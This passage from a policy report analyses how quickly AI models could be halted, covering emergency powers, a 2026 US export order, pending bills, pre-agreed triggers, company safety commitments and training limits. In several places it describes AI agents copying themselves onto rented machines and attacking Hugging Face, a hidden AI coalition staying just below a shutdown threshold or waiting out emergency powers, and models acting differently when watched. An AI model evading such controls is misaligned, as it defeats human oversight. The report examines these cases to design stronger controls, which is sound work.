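A law could instead let several officials act independently. Suppose five officials receive the same warning and each takes ten days on average to believe it, with delays that vary as in the earlier model of waiting for signatures. If any one of them can order a halt, the average wait is 2 days. If three of the five must agree, it is about 8 days, and if all five must, about 23. But letting any one official act also makes needless halts more likely. If each official has a 2 per cent chance of ordering one in a given year, the chance that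 at least one does is almost 10 per cent. Officials who read the same briefings would believe or doubt them together, so the actual time saved would be smaller.

Emergency powers speed up execution only where the obstacle is legal. They can let police enter a data centre without waiting for a warrant, but the police still need an engineer who knows which machines to disconnect. The powers also generally do not apply outside the country that invokes them.

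#### The American order of June 2026

The US government has already halted advanced AI models under ordinary export-control law, without declaring an emergency. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models, even inside the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic disabled all access to both models late the same day (Fortune, 2026).

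The order covered only foreigners, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It did so because it had no time to cut off only the people the order covered.

Nobody outside the executive had to approve the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish it, and that Anthropic said only that the letter cited "national security authorities". When Congress passed the export-control law in 2018, it exempted most decisions under the law from ordinary court review. Two weeks after the order, Commerce allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, in a later letter quoted by Reddie (2026). According to DW, Commerce lifted all the restrictions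 the following week, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them.

Execution took hours in this case because a single cooperative company ran the models on computers it could control. An order to a developer would do much less about copies that had already escaped, or about a model that anyone could download.

A government power to order a halt would have saved little time in the Hugging Face attack, because no official knew there was anything to halt until OpenAI recognised the agents as its own.

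### Proposals to halt AI systems

On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for a law that would let the state order an immediate shutdown of dangerous AI models in an emergency. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would also have to develop verified shutdown procedures for their models. The state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. Independent testing would cover training and development as well as release.

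The governor's announcement leaves open which official would give the order, what would count as an emergency, how long a shutdown could last and who could overturn it. The legislature would have to settle these questions. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly from January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A California law passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028, though an urgent law can take effect at once if it wins a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

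Three proposals in the US Congress would also create a power to block dangerous models, and all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. None of them is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill on transparency, audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's later revision would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have less to judge a model against.

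Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government could stop a release by withholding approval. Slow decisions by officials would then delay the release rather than the government's response. But the requirement would not necessarily cover a model that its developer is still testing, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test.

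Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The commerce secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous and issue emergency halt orders.

| Proposal | Who could order a halt | On what finding | Review | When the power would begin |
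|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | The state | An emergency involving a dangerous model | Left to the legislature | When a law takes effect |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The federal government, through a Commerce regulator | The model is dangerous | Ordinary court review, unless Congress limits it | After enactment |
| MONITOR Act | The same, by refusing approval | The model has not earned approval | Ordinary court review, unless Congress limits it | After enactment |
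| SAFE AI Act | The commerce secretary | Unacceptable danger, or an emergency | Ordinary court review, unless Congress limits it | Almost immediately for emergency halts |

Under general American law, a company can challenge a federal agency's final order in court unless Congress has ruled that out. Hashim and colleagues mention no special court procedure in any of the three, and they mention a start date only for SAFE.

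They say SAFE's biggest problem is time, because most of its measures would begin only after 18 months. If the president signed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, long after the dates in Amodei's forecast. The power to order emergency halts would take effect almost at once, so for those 18 months the commerce secretary could stop a model within hours but would have no evaluators inside the companies to warn that it was dangerous. Congress would be speeding up the decision first, and detection and acceptance later. Judging by the July attack, speeding up detection and acceptance first would probably save more time.

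#### Who has to be convinced

Public acceptance of an emergency power also depends on what the law requires the government to show before using it. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the government block the release of a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to impose the block. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, points out that much would depend on the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent", and questions whether companies should write such tests themselves.

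A bipartisan House bill written after the Hugging Face attack is broader. It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems that the department judged capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Officials can establish a model's capabilities before it does anything wrong, whereas proof of imminent harm may come too late. But many useful models may be capable of catastrophic harm in the wrong hands, and that finding alone gives officials no reason to halt a model at one time rather than another.

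Even a well-written test needs an official who is willing to apply it. The commerce secretary works for the president, and President Trump dismissed the warnings of September 2026 within a day. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, instead wants an expert agency with its own funding, and default rules that take effect if the agency misses its deadlines. But Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court now lets presidents fire the heads of most independent agencies, so the agency may not stay independent if a president disagrees with it.

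None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws, so California and the federal government could both end up with the power to halt a model. They would then be like two of the independent officials described earlier, in that only one would have to believe a warning for the model to be halted. California's power would also raise the risk of a needless shutdown for everyone who uses the model outside the state.

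### Deliberation after the act

An official who halts a model immediately skips the kind of deliberation that Kennedy found so useful during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. A short expiry date on the emergency power restores some of that deliberation, because anyone who wants to extend the power must make their case while the evidence is fresh. The expiry date doesn't delay the first response, but it does force officials to prepare for a vote during the crisis. France's 12-day limit was long enough in 2015, when parliament needed only one week. A hidden coalition of AI systems could also use a fixed date to work out how long to wait. If dormant copies of a model stay inactive until the power lapses, legislators may wrongly conclude that the emergency measures worked.

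Mandatory votes work best when emergency powers expire unless the legislature votes to extend them. If the powers continue by default, a busy or divided legislature never has to discuss them. The legislature must also be able to meet, and the leader must not be able to dissolve it as Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag. The French constitution forbids the president to dissolve the National Assembly while using the exceptional powers of Article 16, which are stronger than those of a state of emergency.

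How much court review delays emergency action depends on when it happens. Anthropic's draft requires a judge's approval first, which might take hours or days. In urgent cases, American surveillance law lets the attorney general authorise a wiretap on a suspected foreign agent immediately, but requires an application to a court within seven days. French administrative judges have 48 hours to rule on urgent complaints that an official has violated a basic freedom. Without a deadline, courts can be much slower. President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later.

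Judges can also make mistakes, and lifting a halt on a dangerous model may be impossible to undo. A law could keep the halt in place until the court rules, provided the court must rule within days. The halt would harm the company and its customers during those days, as well as patients if hospitals depend on the model.

Writing down a decision takes only minutes. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a named person record each major decision before acting on it, along with who objected and whether anyone can still reverse it. They suggest judging an authority that can order stops by how many decisions changed after a challenge, not by how many stops it ordered. They also regard a power to stop as only a claim until someone has used or tested it.

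Later review is much more useful if the first measure is reversible. Anthropic could switch Mythos back on in June, but nobody can restore a model after deleting every copy of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A law could let one official order a pause immediately but require approval from a judge or a vote before anyone destroys the weights. Waiting for that approval doesn't weaken the response as long as the pause holds, but if copies keep escaping, officials may have to destroy them before a judge can rule.

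## Triggers agreed in advance

An emergency power has no effect until an official believes the warning and decides to act. A trigger removes that decision because people have agreed in advance on a condition and the action that follows when it is met.

### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a cloud company and its regulator agree on a rule for AI agents that copy themselves. If the same unidentified agent appears on 500 rented machines, the company will cut those machines off from the internet for 48 hours. The number of machines is the indicator, and 500 is the threshold. The company's security team has to certify the count. The action is cutting the machines off, and its duration is 48 hours. The rule may also include an override, such as letting the company and the regulator reconnect the machines early if both agree.

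Any of these parts can make the trigger fail. The agents may hide from the count or already be out of control by the time there are 500 copies. A security team that fears losing customers may keep recounting. If the machines come back online after 48 hours and nobody has cleaned them, the agents can carry on.

A trigger lets the company and the regulator deliberate before a crisis. They can argue about the number 500 for months and ask hospitals which machines they depend on. Agreement is also easier while nobody knows whose machines will shut down. But they have to deliberate without the facts of the crisis. Kennedy's advisers changed their minds in October 1962 partly because they learned during the week how many missiles an air strike would miss, and no rule written a year earlier could have accounted for that.

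Triggers agreed in advance can shorten the time people take to accept that action is needed, as well as the time they take to decide what to do. If the trigger is 500 copied agents, people only have to accept that there are 500 of them, not that they are dangerous.

Pre-delegation differs from an automatic trigger because a person still has to judge whether the agreed circumstances have arrived. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack was under way and they could not reach him in time. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate could start a nuclear war under this authority if communications failed.

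Standing authority has worked better in aviation. On 11 September 2001, Ben Sliney was on his first day as national operations manager at the Federal Aviation Administration. At about 09:42, shortly after a plane hit the Pentagon, he ordered every aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely. Nobody had written a trigger for four simultaneous hijackings, but Sliney had the authority to act without one. Pre-delegation saves only the time it takes to get permission, so it would not have helped if Sliney had doubted the reports.

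### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six governments to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments expected Russia or China to veto any later attempt to restore the sanctions, so they negotiated a procedure called "snapback". Any state in the agreement could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking its promises. The old UN sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that vote, and none could use its veto to block them.

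France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent the notification on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed. On 26 September, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four. The sanctions returned the next evening, 30 days after the notification.

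That is quick for a divided Security Council, but the three governments had waited years before starting the procedure. Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019, a year after the United States left the agreement. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, when the limit was 3.67. The three governments held back because they still hoped to negotiate, and they acted in 2025 partly because the procedure was due to expire on 18 October. The sanctions returned more than six years after the first breach, and the procedure took only 30 days of that time.

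Governments also disagreed about who could certify a breach. When the United States tried to start the procedure in August 2020, 13 of the other 14 Council members objected that it had left the agreement, and the Council took no action. Russia and China also called the 2025 notification invalid and refused to recognise the restored sanctions. Even when a trigger avoids a Council veto, governments can still refuse to enforce the result.

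### Stock-market halts

American exchanges introduced automatic trading halts, or "circuit breakers", after the crash of October 1987. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent during the afternoon and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The market-wide halt did not start because it required a fall of at least 10 per cent, and a larger one that late in the day.

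A much smaller trigger did work. At 14:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the future's price began to recover. Many individual shares had no such pause and kept falling, some to a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Regulators then added pauses for single shares and lowered the first market-wide threshold to a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500, which now halts trading for 15 minutes. The index reached this threshold on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On three of those four days it closed lower than at the halt. This doesn't mean that the halts failed, because they were meant to give people time to think, not to stop prices from falling. Nobody knows how the market would have behaved without them.

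China had a worse experience in January 2016 with a new rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 4 January, investors who feared being locked in rushed to sell after the pause, and the market closed within minutes. The same thing happened on 7 January, less than half an hour after the opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. Economists call this the "magnet effect", in which people rush to trade before a threshold stops them and so push prices towards it.

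### Pandemic bonds and automatic budget cuts

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds, which were meant to get money to poor countries faster than fundraising had during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Investors earned high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. For a coronavirus, the conditions included a minimum number of deaths, spread to several countries, continuing growth, and at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began.

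COVID-19 met all the conditions in mid-April 2020, about 15 weeks after the first report from Wuhan. By then there were more than two million confirmed cases. The bonds and related insurance contracts paid about $196 million to 64 countries. They had paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, even though it killed more than 2,200 people, because too few people died in any second country. Critics, including the former World Bank economist Olga Jonas, argued that the conditions made the money arrive too late to contain an outbreak. The World Bank did not issue a second set.

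The conditions were strict because investors, who could not get their money back after a false alarm, wanted to be almost certain that a pandemic was real before they paid. Waiting for that certainty made the bonds slow to pay out.

Congress has tried to use triggers on itself. A 1985 law ordered automatic spending cuts, called sequestration, whenever the US budget deficit exceeded a yearly target. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down part of the law because it gave the job of certifying the cuts to an official whom Congress could remove. Congress chose a new certifier the next year, but it also relaxed the targets. In 1990, facing cuts of about $100 billion, Congress replaced the system.

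In August 2011 Congress tried again, giving a committee until 23 November to agree on savings of $1.2 trillion. If it failed, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013. The cuts were meant to be so unpleasant that both parties would prefer a deal, but the committee still didn't reach one. Congress postponed the cuts by two months, and they began on 1 March. When unpaid leave for air traffic controllers delayed flights in April, Congress changed the rules within a week. It then loosened the spending limits four more times between 2013 and 2019.

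| Trigger | Who certifies | Action | Duration | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran snapback | Any state in the agreement | UN sanctions return after 30 days | Indefinite | The Security Council, unless a permanent member vetoes |
| US market halt | The exchanges' computers | Trading stops | 15 minutes at the first threshold | Nobody, in practice |
| Pandemic bonds | An outside modelling firm | Investors' money goes to poor countries | Permanent | Nobody, under the contract |
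| Budget cuts of 2013 | The president's budget office | Spending falls across most programmes | Yearly, until 2021 | Congress, by passing a law |

Congress could easily loosen the budget cuts because they were meant to bind Congress itself. Iran's opponents could rely on snapback because the governments that disliked it could not amend it on their own. The market halts are the fastest of the four because a computer certifies a number everyone can see and the action is over in minutes.

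### When a doubtful alarm is worth acting on

Whether to act on a weak alarm depends on the costs of waiting and of being wrong. Let q be the probability that an alarm is true, h the harm a real threat does each day, T the number of days needed to check the alarm, and C the cost of acting when there is no threat. Acting at once is better on average when

qhT > (1 − q)C

The left side is the expected harm that acting now would prevent, and the right side is the expected loss from acting when no action was needed.

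In the earlier example of a rare threat, about 8 per cent of alarms were true. If q = 0.083, T = 5 and h = 1, the left side is 0.415 and C must be below about 0.45, so a mistaken response must do less harm than a real threat does in half a day. The limit is so low because there are eleven false alarms for every true one, and responding to each false alarm does harm C.

Better evidence raises the limit quickly. With warning systems of the quality assumed earlier, each further independent alarm multiplies it by nine:

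| Independent alarms | Probability of a real threat | Highest acceptable C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 45% | 4.1 |
| 3 | 88% | 37 |

This favours triggers with several steps. One alarm might pause a single test, two might disconnect a data centre, and only a third would justify an irreversible action.

Suppose the action is a pause that causes a loss of k per day and ends as soon as the check finds nothing. Then C = kT, T cancels out, and the rule becomes qh > (1 − q)k. When q is 8 per cent, k must be less than about an eleventh of the daily harm, h, however long the check takes. Deleting a model's weights, by contrast, causes the full loss at once, even if the alarm turns out to be false an hour later.

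The rule assumes that harm builds up evenly, that the action works, and that people will know the truth after T days. The first assumption fails if it will soon be too late to act, and hT should then be replaced by the total loss from waiting. If that loss were 1,000, even an alarm with an 8 per cent chance of being right would justify an action costing about 90. People who disagree about AI risk disagree largely about the size of this loss, so the formula identifies the estimate they need to discuss but can't settle their disagreement.

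OpenAI's staff faced such a choice on 27 June 2026, when they let the test continue despite the alert about the agents' message board. Pausing it for a day would probably have caused little disruption, so even a small chance of something serious might have justified a pause, though this is easier to see in hindsight. A company whose monitors raise a hundred alerts a month cannot pause testing for a day after each one, so an automatic rule would need to apply only to the alerts that matter.

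### Triggers that an AI can anticipate

An AI system can read a published rule and plan around it. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, considers what happens to market halts when AI traders understand people much better than people understand them. He agrees that halts have contained flash crashes by giving people time to work out what is happening. But an AI trader could exploit a halt by selling ahead of the threshold, which would strengthen the magnet effect, by triggering the halt to keep rivals from trading, or by positioning itself for when trading resumes.

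Brunnermeier thinks a "kill switch" for AI trading is partly an illusion. Traders protect themselves with offsetting positions, and a sudden shutdown would leave many of these half finished. Lenders would demand more collateral, and most of the ready buyers and sellers would disappear because they are algorithms too. Once a market depends on AI traders, the authorities may not dare to use the switch.

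He proposes keeping a separate, slower market for people. It would be less efficient on ordinary days, but essential trading could move there if the AI market failed, and people would keep their trading skills. Outside finance, a similar precaution would make an AI shutdown more credible. If a hospital can switch to another system within an hour, the people who certify the trigger have one less reason to hesitate.

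In Brunnermeier's view, requiring a person to approve large trades also has problems. If the threshold is too high, AI systems act unchecked when it matters most, and if it is too low, tired supervisors approve everything. Even an alert supervisor may not understand a trade, and would then be legally responsible for it even though nobody was in control.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, also doubt that trading halts will hold back AI traders that anticipate them and move to other markets. But they argue that central banks should set up lending facilities that start automatically, because officials who deliberate first may act too late.

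They use a model in which investors decide whether to run, meaning to sell or withdraw their money, or to stay. Let θ be the share of investors whose exit the system can survive. Staying costs c and brings in b if there is no crisis. AI traders, a share μ of the total, always get out if they run, while people get out in time with probability p. A run then happens whenever θ is below

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ]

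Suppose c/b = 0.5 and p = 0.6. Then θ* is 0.3 with no AI traders and 0.4 if half the traders are AIs. A system that can survive the exit of 35 per cent of investors would be safe in the first case but suffer a run in the second, even with the same finances, because investors run sooner when they expect others to get out faster.

An automatic facility can weaken this motive. If everyone knows that the central bank will step in once prices have fallen by, say, 10 per cent, AI traders have no reason to coordinate on a strategy that pays off only after a 20 per cent fall. But investors who count on a rescue may take bigger risks beforehand.

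The two papers seem to disagree about whether predictable rules are good because they mostly describe different actions. Predictability helps when the promised action removes the reason for an attack, as a price floor does, but hurts when the action creates something to exploit, such as a deadline for selling. Both arguments are theoretical, and Brunnermeier presents his as preparation for a bad scenario, not as a forecast.

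A hostile AI coalition could evade the cloud company's rule by stopping at 499 machines. It could also set off false alarms until the company raised the threshold. Keeping the threshold secret or choosing it at random would make it riskier to try to stay just below it. If the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 500 machines, a coalition that reached 300 machines would have a 50 per cent chance of triggering the rule. But outsiders cannot easily check that a company is obeying a secret threshold.

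### If-then commitments by AI companies

AI companies began to adopt triggers of their own in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. In September 2024, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, popularised the name "if-then commitments" for such promises, which require a company to have certain safeguards in place if its model can do a certain dangerous thing.

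The indicator is usually a capability, such as helping people without specialist training to make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to measure it. Some novices try a series of steps resembling part of the task with the model's help, others try without it, and evaluators compare how often each group succeeds. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic's policy required safeguards for each level of capability and committed the company to pause if it fell behind on them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

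Companies acted on some of these promises. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for weapons. OpenAI did much the same for its ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company waited for proof, which is sensible when a warning is uncertain and extra safeguards are a fairly small burden.

The promises that were harder to keep fared worse. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a "binary trigger" that stopped training unless the company could be certain that a model would be safe. An executive said that such a promise made little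 sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed the lack of effective regulation.

The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a safety roadmap and risk reports, with rules for external review. Anthropic revised it again in April and May.

Anthropic's critics had understood the pause as a firm promise. One participant in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees had said that the policy bound the company in advance. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted any company's safety promises.

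Anthropic's reason has some merit. A company that pauses alone bears all the losses from pausing, while the reduction in risk benefits everyone and may be small if its rivals carry on. But Anthropic could have reasoned the same way in 2023, so the commitment was always most likely to fail when keeping it would hurt the company. Anthropic could rewrite the rule that was supposed to bind it, as Congress could with its budget cuts.

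Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic nonetheless postponed a new model's release by six weeks and limited its use by employees, because its safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions were not good enough, Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company may extend the delay in January. No outsider could have predicted the delay from a published threshold, and only Anthropic will judge whether the safeguards are ready.

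Anthropic will also try waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to train others. A fixed wait doesn't depend on an indicator that could be manipulated, and nobody has to certify a danger before it applies. But the wait also delays harmless models, and two weeks may be too short to find a problem.

### Limits on what models may learn

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a trigger for the whole industry. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The model gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and

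perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

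Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measurements but finds three problems with basing a limit on loss.

Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks and receive feedback. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an overall measure of capability. The Chinese report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives another of Kaplan's examples, in which GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

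The second problem Kaplan raises is that companies could easily game the limit by changing training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. The third is that they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

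Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover more of the danger, but they are harder to reduce to a number that rivals would accept.

He also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, many of them with far fewer. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10^26 operations as its threshold. Lawmakers chose a threshold that was easy to measure, but within about a year many of the most capable models were apparently below it.

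#### Gaming the number

Even honest companies could disagree about a loss limit. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 70, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125. Their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56, so a rule to stop any model below 0.68 would stop only the second. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove this difference.

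Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a company that trains a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would be almost as useful, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might not agree on whether a new training method was a genuine improvement or a way around the limit.

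Larsen and colleagues also worry that, under a limit, researchers would keep finding better training methods without using them. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit because it gains time and companies could improve it later. They want a third party to judge compliance, but Pachocki's proposal does not name one.

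An alternative is to limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. Companies would then have a reason to relabel this work as safety research or product development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would therefore rather include some harmless work in the definition than miss work that speeds up progress. A definition that covered everything a company does would be the hardest to evade, but it would also restrict safety research.

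Models may game an indicator themselves. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which models behaved differently when they thought somebody was watching. If a model can recognise a test, passing it is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use, and a trigger based on the test may never fire.

#### Reluctance to certify

A company that certifies its own model as dangerous delays its own sales, so it has a reason to run one more test, just as the three European governments had reasons to give Iran more time. Reversing the default helps, because the agreed action then happens unless someone intervenes. Anthropic's old rule worked this way on paper, since training had to stop unless the company could show that it was safe. But the company also judged the evidence and could change the rule.

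Outside certifiers have fewer reasons to hesitate, provided they can see the evidence and publish what they find. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that third parties monitor how much AI research AI systems carry out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company uses its computing power. METR has already examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A rival deciding whether to obey a shared limit would therefore have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence.

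A government body might be able to see every company's secrets without passing them on. According to Johnson, Amodei suggests that Congress could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is necessary. He prefers pausing until safeguards are ready over limiting computing power, because such pauses reward companies for making their models safer. If the centre could decide case by case, the arrangement would be closer to pre-delegation than to a trigger.

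## Whether plans and exercises shorten the response

Governments and companies make plans much more readily than they agree to triggers, because nobody is obliged to follow a plan. A plan can still save time in a crisis because officials can start from an existing draft, as the US Treasury did in 2008. They also have less reason to argue about who is in charge if a manual such as the UK government's *The Amber Book* (2025) already sets out each department's role. Exercises let people practise those roles and find mistakes in the plan before a crisis.

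These advantages mostly shorten the decision and execution stages. In the earlier example of AI agents copying themselves onto rented computers, officials acted 12 hours too late. A plan that halved both stages would save 9 hours but still leave them 3 hours late, because most of the delay came from doubting the warning. An exercise might save more time if it taught them to recognise such an attack.

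### Confidence and speed

Health services hold many emergency exercises, and researchers have studied these more than most other kinds. Skryabina and colleagues reviewed several dozen studies of them in 2017. Participants generally knew more and felt more confident afterwards, and organisers found gaps in their plans. Hardly any of the studies followed participants into a real emergency, so the reviewers could not estimate how much time an exercise saves.

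Skryabina and colleagues questioned health workers who had responded to the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017. Those who had taken part in exercises said they had felt better prepared. But fire crews took just over two hours to reach the arena, according to the public inquiry. Earlier exercises had shown that the police officer coordinating the first response would have too much to do, but nobody had fixed the problem. An exercise can therefore make many responders feel better prepared without making the whole response faster.

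The evidence is better for drills, in which people carry out the task itself. At Southmead Hospital in Bristol, all maternity staff began to practise emergencies together every year. One of these is cord prolapse, in which the umbilical cord slips out ahead of the baby and may cut off its oxygen. Once the training began, staff delivered babies much sooner after diagnosing a prolapse.

Written instructions can help too. Arriaga and colleagues (2013) ran 106 simulated emergencies with 17 surgical teams and randomly chose the ones in which teams could use a checklist. The teams missed far fewer essential steps when they had one.

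In IBM's 2023 survey of companies that had data breaches, those with a response team and a tested plan took 54 days less to find and contain a breach than those with neither. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, the US Navy opened a school where fighter pilots practised against realistic opponents, and its pilots then did much better in combat. The Air Force, which had no such school at the time, did not improve.

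| Preparation | Measure | Without | With | Type of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maternity drills, Bristol | Median time from diagnosis to delivery | 25 minutes | 14.5 minutes | Before and after |
| Surgical checklists | Essential steps missed | 23% | 6% | Randomised, in simulations |
| Response team and tested plan | Time to find and contain a data breach | 306 days | 252 days | Between companies |
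| Navy fighter school | Enemy aircraft shot down per aircraft lost | 2.4 | 12.5 | Before and after |

The surgical trial is the most rigorous of these, but it took place in a simulator. Companies that test their plans probably have better security in other ways, and the Navy also improved its radar support during the war. When 12 Scottish maternity units adopted the Bristol training in a randomised trial, the condition of newborn babies did not measurably improve.

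In all four cases, people prepared for a narrow task they knew they would have to perform. Engineers could practise isolating a data centre in the same way, and would probably get faster at it. A cabinet that talks through an invented crisis once every few years gets much less practice, and the next real crisis may be quite different from the one it discussed.

### The preparedness index and COVID-19

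The Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019, two months before the first reports of COVID-19. The index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and one indicator was whether a country had exercised its plans. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, but both went on to have some of the highest reported death rates among rich countries.

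Haider and colleagues (2020) tested whether countries with higher scores detected the new virus sooner. The scores barely predicted how many days passed between 31 December 2019 and a country's first confirmed case. A country's risk of importing the virus from China was a much better predictor. But the time to the first confirmed case is a poor measure of alertness, since a country cannot confirm a case before the virus arrives. When Haider and colleagues adjusted for the share of people over 65, the scores did not predict death rates either.

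A 2022 Lancet study of 177 countries found no clear link between preparedness scores and COVID-19 infection rates. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

Ledesma and colleagues (2023), some of whom had worked on the index, objected that many earlier comparisons relied on reported deaths. Poor countries tend to miss more deaths, which makes them look more successful than they are, and they also have younger populations. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, and adjusted them for age. On this measure, countries with higher index scores had lower death rates, although the United States remained a clear exception.

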